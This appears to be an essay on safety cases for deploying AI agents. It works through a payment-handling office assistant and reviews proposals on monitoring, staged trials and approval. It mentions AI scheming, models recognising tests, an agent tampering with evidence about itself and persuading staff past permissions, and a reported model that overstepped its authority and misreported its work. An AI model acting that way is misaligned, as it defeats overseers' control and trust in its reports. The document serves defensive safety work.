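Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). British regulations from 1992 require them for offshore energy installations, and makers of cars, medical technology and military aircraft use them too. The regulator usually sets a goal, and the company must argue that its design meets it. No nuclear plant can rule out a leak completely, so a named "risk owner" has to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Under a British principle, the owner can stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

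Safety cases can also become a formality, merely confirming a decision somebody has already made. Engineers call such a document "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues see this danger in AI, where most proposals have the developer argue from tests of a finished model. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout its design, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. The office assistant's developers should therefore start writing the safety case when they choose its tools. Deciding never to let the assistant edit suppliers' bank details may do more for safety than any later test.

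*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is one of the proposals to apply safety cases to the most capable AI models. It defines deployment to include giving a system to certain users, so even a trial with five clerks would need a case. But it doesn't cover companies that build products on somebody else's model, as most agent developers do.

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it had not reached, explaining that each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. That reasoning is fair for a claim about everything a new model might do. But a claim about what one assistant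 can do to one firm's bank account in eight weeks is far narrower, and ordinary software can enforce much of it.

### A trial run on a coding agent

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft safety case for an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people. RobotCorp wants an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The researchers looked at harm from the agent's mistakes and from scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals.

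The researchers began with Google DeepMind's published case that its model couldn't scheme well enough to cause severe harm, and found that a customer could hardly use that case. It covered use inside Google under Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. The researchers took "severe" to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. They report that the leading AI companies don't supply safety cases written for customers, so the office assistant's developers would have to build most of their own from scratch.

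The team listed 18 defeaters and resolved only one. The agent might act faster than its overseers could respond. It might recognise a test and behave better. Several safeguards might share a weakness and fail together. The team had also set a target of one in 10,000 without working out how to derive that number.

The researchers could not make the case for deployment, so they added monitoring of the agent's code and a way to take harmful code down, and changed the robots to help them cope if bad code got through. RobotCorp then had to decide whether to invest in these safeguards and gather evidence about them, instead of whether to deploy. This was a 12-week paper exercise, and there is no evidence yet that the new safeguards work. It is still a good example of what a safety case is for, because a company that asked only whether the agent had passed its tests would not have learned what was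 missing.

The team also compared its draft with official guidance on dishonest employees and found that the draft had overlooked the staff around the agent. An agent might influence them, or help one of them do harm. The office assistant's developers could easily make the same mistake if they plan for forged invoices from outside but forget about a clerk who wants to pay a friend.

### Proposals for the gate

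The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends release criteria that match an agent's level of autonomy, the sensitivity of the field it works in and the range of things it can do. An assistant that drafts emails for a florist would have to meet less demanding criteria than one that pays bills from a law firm's client account, even if both ran on the same model. Developers would build the tests, the organisation using the agent would set criteria for its own setting and decide how much autonomy to allow, and outside evaluators would check the results. The Consensus gives no thresholds, so two developers could both follow it and require very different evidence.

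*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) was written for US defence and intelligence agencies, which already separate developmental tests, in controlled conditions, from operational tests, in realistic ones. It recommends that an AI model enter operational tests only after doing well enough in developmental ones. The model should begin with low-stakes work, such as automating documents, with few permissions and no classified information, and move gradually to work that matters more.

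The agency would write down acceptable failure rates before any testing. The memo suggests specifying the maximum number of failures of each kind that testers with a given level of experience should find in a given number of hours. That maximum can be zero. Pistillo and Stix admit that nobody can yet set a precise threshold for scheming, so they would use the rates to identify clearly intolerable results.

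If a monitor flags a suspicious action during an operational test, the testers save everything that led up to it, return the model to the controlled environment and run thousands of simulations from that point to see what it might have done next. The office assistant's developers could do the same with a near miss. If the assistant starts to fill in a payment to a strange account and the clerk cancels it, they could replay the moment many times and count how often the assistant submits the payment.

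Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for scheming. Their list of tests reflects that focus, as it includes sabotage and deliberate lying but hardly covers ordinary mistakes such as misreading an invoice. The order they recommend suits tests for ordinary mistakes just as well.

### When to let the first outsiders in

Neither proposal settles how much a developer must know before the trial starts. Some people would require something close to proof that the agent is safe, and their argument is strongest for systems that could do enormous harm. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail, so test results alone can't provide the assurance that safety-critical work needs. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*,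 argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects that companies under so much pressure to continue would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". People who never agreed to a trial could add that its value to the developer is no reason for them to bear the risk.

No test can supply the required proof. Pistillo and Stix know of no evaluation that can show a model to be reliable, only ones that can show that it isn't. Requiring proof for a whole agent would therefore rule out nearly every trial, including trials of agents that would have spared people tedious or error-prone work. Westover himself notes that holding models back delays their benefits and may leave people outside the companies unaware of what the newest models can do. Requiring proof makes much more sense for a single action.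 Developers may be able to show that the bank will refuse a payment to an unverified account, even though they can't prove that the office assistant will always read an invoice correctly.

Others would release early, because only real users can supply the missing evidence. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that even a skilled team of testers can't draw out a model's full abilities and risks the way internet users will after release. The Oxford study of medical advice supports this view for ordinary users, since results from exam questions and simulated patients didn't predict how people would do. Another six months of sandbox testing may only make a developer better at passing sandbox tests.

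But Mowshowitz concludes from this that companies should set their limits with a margin for what testers miss, which is a reason for more caution before release. Relying on users to find faults that a sandbox would have revealed also exposes them to avoidable harm. OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its authority and misreported its work, so the company found out without any customer losing anything. Users also don't reliably notice what goes wrong. And a trial that starts early may be hard to keep small. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz predicts that people will take the human out of the loop once the human no longer contributes, and a clerk who has approved 500 correct payments in a row will look like an unnecessary expense.

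A third approach asks for different evidence at different times. Before a trial, the developer shows that the possible harm has a tolerable limit and that the trial will teach something. Before expansion, the developer shows that the agent performs well with real users. Only users can supply some of the evidence, but this approach still limits the harm they may be exposed to. Regulators treat new heart valves this way, and the RobotCorp team ended up with roughly the same approach when it replaced a decision it could not justify with a smaller one.

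A developer who can't list every way an agent might fail can still limit the harm if the limit depends on what the agent can reach rather than on a list of failures. An assistant with no access to the personnel files can't leak them, even if nobody thought of the request that would have made it try. People can check the agent's permissions, but the agent might still get around them by persuading someone with wider permissions.

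A developer could also call any trial informative, so one check is to ask what the developer would do after each possible result. If the office assistant would go to fifty more firms whether the clerk corrects 1% of its payments or 10%, the developer does not intend to use that result. Another danger is that a trial with no formal end becomes a release. The RobotCorp case addresses this by having its top claim expire after three months and by suspending the agent's right to add code if the model changes, until somebody has validated the new version.

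### Errors that nobody can undo

The third approach is the most reasonable for the office assistant, but it also has to work for agents whose worst error is permanent. Some permanent errors are manageable because the loss is small and the developer can repay it, such as £100 that a firm might never recover from a fraudster. Developers can also often remove the agent's ability to take the permanent action. For example, an agent that tidies a law firm's files could destroy the only copy of a will, so developers can restrict it to moving files to a folder that a person empties.

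The hard cases are agents whose job is to take permanent actions. Imagine an agent that decides which emergency calls need an ambulance, and suppose its developers worry that it would wrongly refuse one to a dying caller once in 10,000 calls. At that rate, a trial of 500 calls has about a 5% chance of causing at least one such death. If nobody dies, the rule of three excludes only rates above 0.6%, which is 60 times the rate that worries the developers. The trial would put callers at risk of death, and the developers would still learn almost nothing about how often the agent causes one.

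Having a dispatcher approve each decision doesn't solve this, since Anthropic's paid testers rejected only about one dangerous command in seven. A better plan is to start in silent mode and then let the agent send ambulances but never refuse them, so that it can't turn a dying caller away. Unneeded trips could still delay help for someone else, so the service would have to cap them. The trial would show how well the agent recognises emergencies, how dispatchers respond to it and how many unneeded trips it causes.

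The trial would not show that the agent can safely refuse an ambulance, and neither would a larger trial of the same kind. The third approach therefore needs an extra condition. When an error is both permanent and too serious to compensate, the developers can't plan to learn its rate from the trial. They have to block the error beforehand in a way that doesn't rely on the agent's judgement, and keep the block when they expand. Silent mode can provide some evidence for removing the block, if the service runs the agent in that mode on enough calls and finds out what happened to each caller. If the developers can't block the error without making the trial pointless, then under the third approach, as under the demand for proof, they shouldn't start the trial.

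### A draft case for the office assistant

The office assistant's first trial can avoid these hard cases. It lasts eight weeks at one firm. The assistant prepares payments, a clerk approves each one, and approved payments go out a day later. The bank's software pays only accounts that the firm has verified by phone, and no more than £2,000 a day in total, so the clerk pays larger bills by hand. The mail system lets the assistant write only to suppliers who have agreed to receive its messages.

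| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Weakest assumption | Finding that would refuse the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst actions are blocked: paying an unverified account, going over the daily limit, or emailing a stranger | Testers take over the assistant's login and fail to do any of these | The assistant has no other route, such as a saved card or a helpful colleague | One forbidden payment or message gets through |
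| The firm can reverse likely errors | Staff practise each repair on the live systems, such as cancelling a waiting payment | Somebody looks at the queue every day | A common error has no repair, or the repair takes longer than the day's delay |
| Known attacks mostly fail | Several outside teams try forged invoices and hidden instructions, and report every attempt | Fraudsters are no more skilled than the testers | More than one attack in 50 changes what the assistant does, or any attack gets past the blocks |
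| People will notice failures | Developers plant errors, including a missing invoice, and time how long the firm takes to find them | Real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones | A planted wrong payment survives the weekly accounts check |
| The firm can stop the trial | The clerk stops the assistant halfway through a payment, without the developers' help | Whoever sees the problem is willing to press the button | A waiting payment leaves after the stop |
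| Users understand the risk | Each user explains what the assistant may get wrong and who pays for it | They will still remember in the sixth week, and felt free to say no | A user believes that the assistant has already checked the bank details |

The thresholds are illustrative, but the developers should set their own before they see any results. If the agent makes even one forbidden payment in a rehearsal, a configuration mistake may have caused it, but the developers should still correct the mistake and run the whole rehearsal again, because they claimed that such a payment couldn't happen.

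The 2,000 clean sandbox tasks don't appear in the table. They suggest that the assistant is worth trying and that the clerk won't face a stream of bad payments. But they provide very little evidence about what happens when the assistant does go wrong, which is the subject of all six claims. An assistant could fail every row despite a perfect sandbox record, or pass them all with a mediocre record that would mean wasted time for the clerk.

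The claims also depend on one another. The daily limit keeps losses small only if somebody notices mistakes. The same clerk watches the queue, spots the errors and presses the stop button, so half the claims in the table could fail while that clerk is on holiday. The RobotCorp team worried about this shared weakness. The firm needs a second person who can do all three jobs, and the assistant should pause when both are away.

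The assistant may misreport its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, so the developers shouldn't count its messages as evidence that people will notice failures. The clerk has to be able to see the bank's record without asking the assistant.

The row on known attacks is probably the weakest, since fraudsters may invent new ones. This is acceptable in the trial because the blocks are supposed to hold even when an attacker has taken control of the assistant. That is why testers in the first row start with the assistant's login. If the developers later let the assistant write to anyone, they lose part of that protection and need to make a new case.

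The last row protects only people inside the firm. People who write to the firm never agreed to let the assistant read their messages, so whoever approves the trial has to decide on their behalf whether the limits are good enough.

### Who should say yes

The largest AI companies make that decision internally. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes similar arrangements, with internal councils at Google DeepMind and, for high-risk cases, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

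People inside a company can say no to a release, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over its models' conduct. A small company with six months of cash left would instead be under pressure to release its office assistant, and few people would be watching.

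Governments don't fill the gap for most agents. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to contribute to standards rather than impose requirements. Private auditors could fill it, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science isn't yet advanced enough to support the current talk of auditing. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody has settled how to measure it, so an auditor has little to verify. Westover adds that auditors who rely on loose judgement may favour some companies over others.

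These objections are weaker for the office assistant, because an outsider doesn't need a theory of machine intelligence to check whether a payment went out after the clerk pressed stop. That is a good reason to write the case as claims that someone could disprove in an afternoon.

The developers should still gather the evidence, since they know the system best, but they shouldn't be able to approve the trial alone. A reviewer from outside the product team should look for defeaters (reasons the case might fail) and be paid the same whatever the conclusion. The firm hosting the trial should decide separately, and either the reviewer or the firm should be able to refuse. The developers shouldn't be able to seek another reviewer without disclosing a refusal. An insurer that covers the losses could be a useful third judge, because it loses money if it is too easily convinced, though it will care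 less about harm that nobody can claim for.

Whoever decides also has to understand the case. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI-written documents can look coherent even when nobody involved has understood them, and that an agent inside a company might tamper with the evidence about itself. They would test whether decision-makers can explain the case, reason with it, predict what the system will do, challenge the argument and revise their view. They haven't yet tried these tests on real decision-makers. Before signing off on the office assistant, for example, a manager should be able to say what happens if a forged invoice arrives while the clerk is on holiday.

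The approval must also apply to the assistant that the firm receives. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) points out that outsiders currently have no way to confirm that the AI system they are using is the one an auditor examined, or that the test record is complete. Developers of some operating systems solve a similar problem by publishing a digital fingerprint for each component, which anyone can compare with their own copy. The office assistant's developers could do this for its instructions, tools and permission settings. They can't do it for a model that runs on a supplier's computers, so they would need the supplier's written promise not to change the model during the eight weeks.
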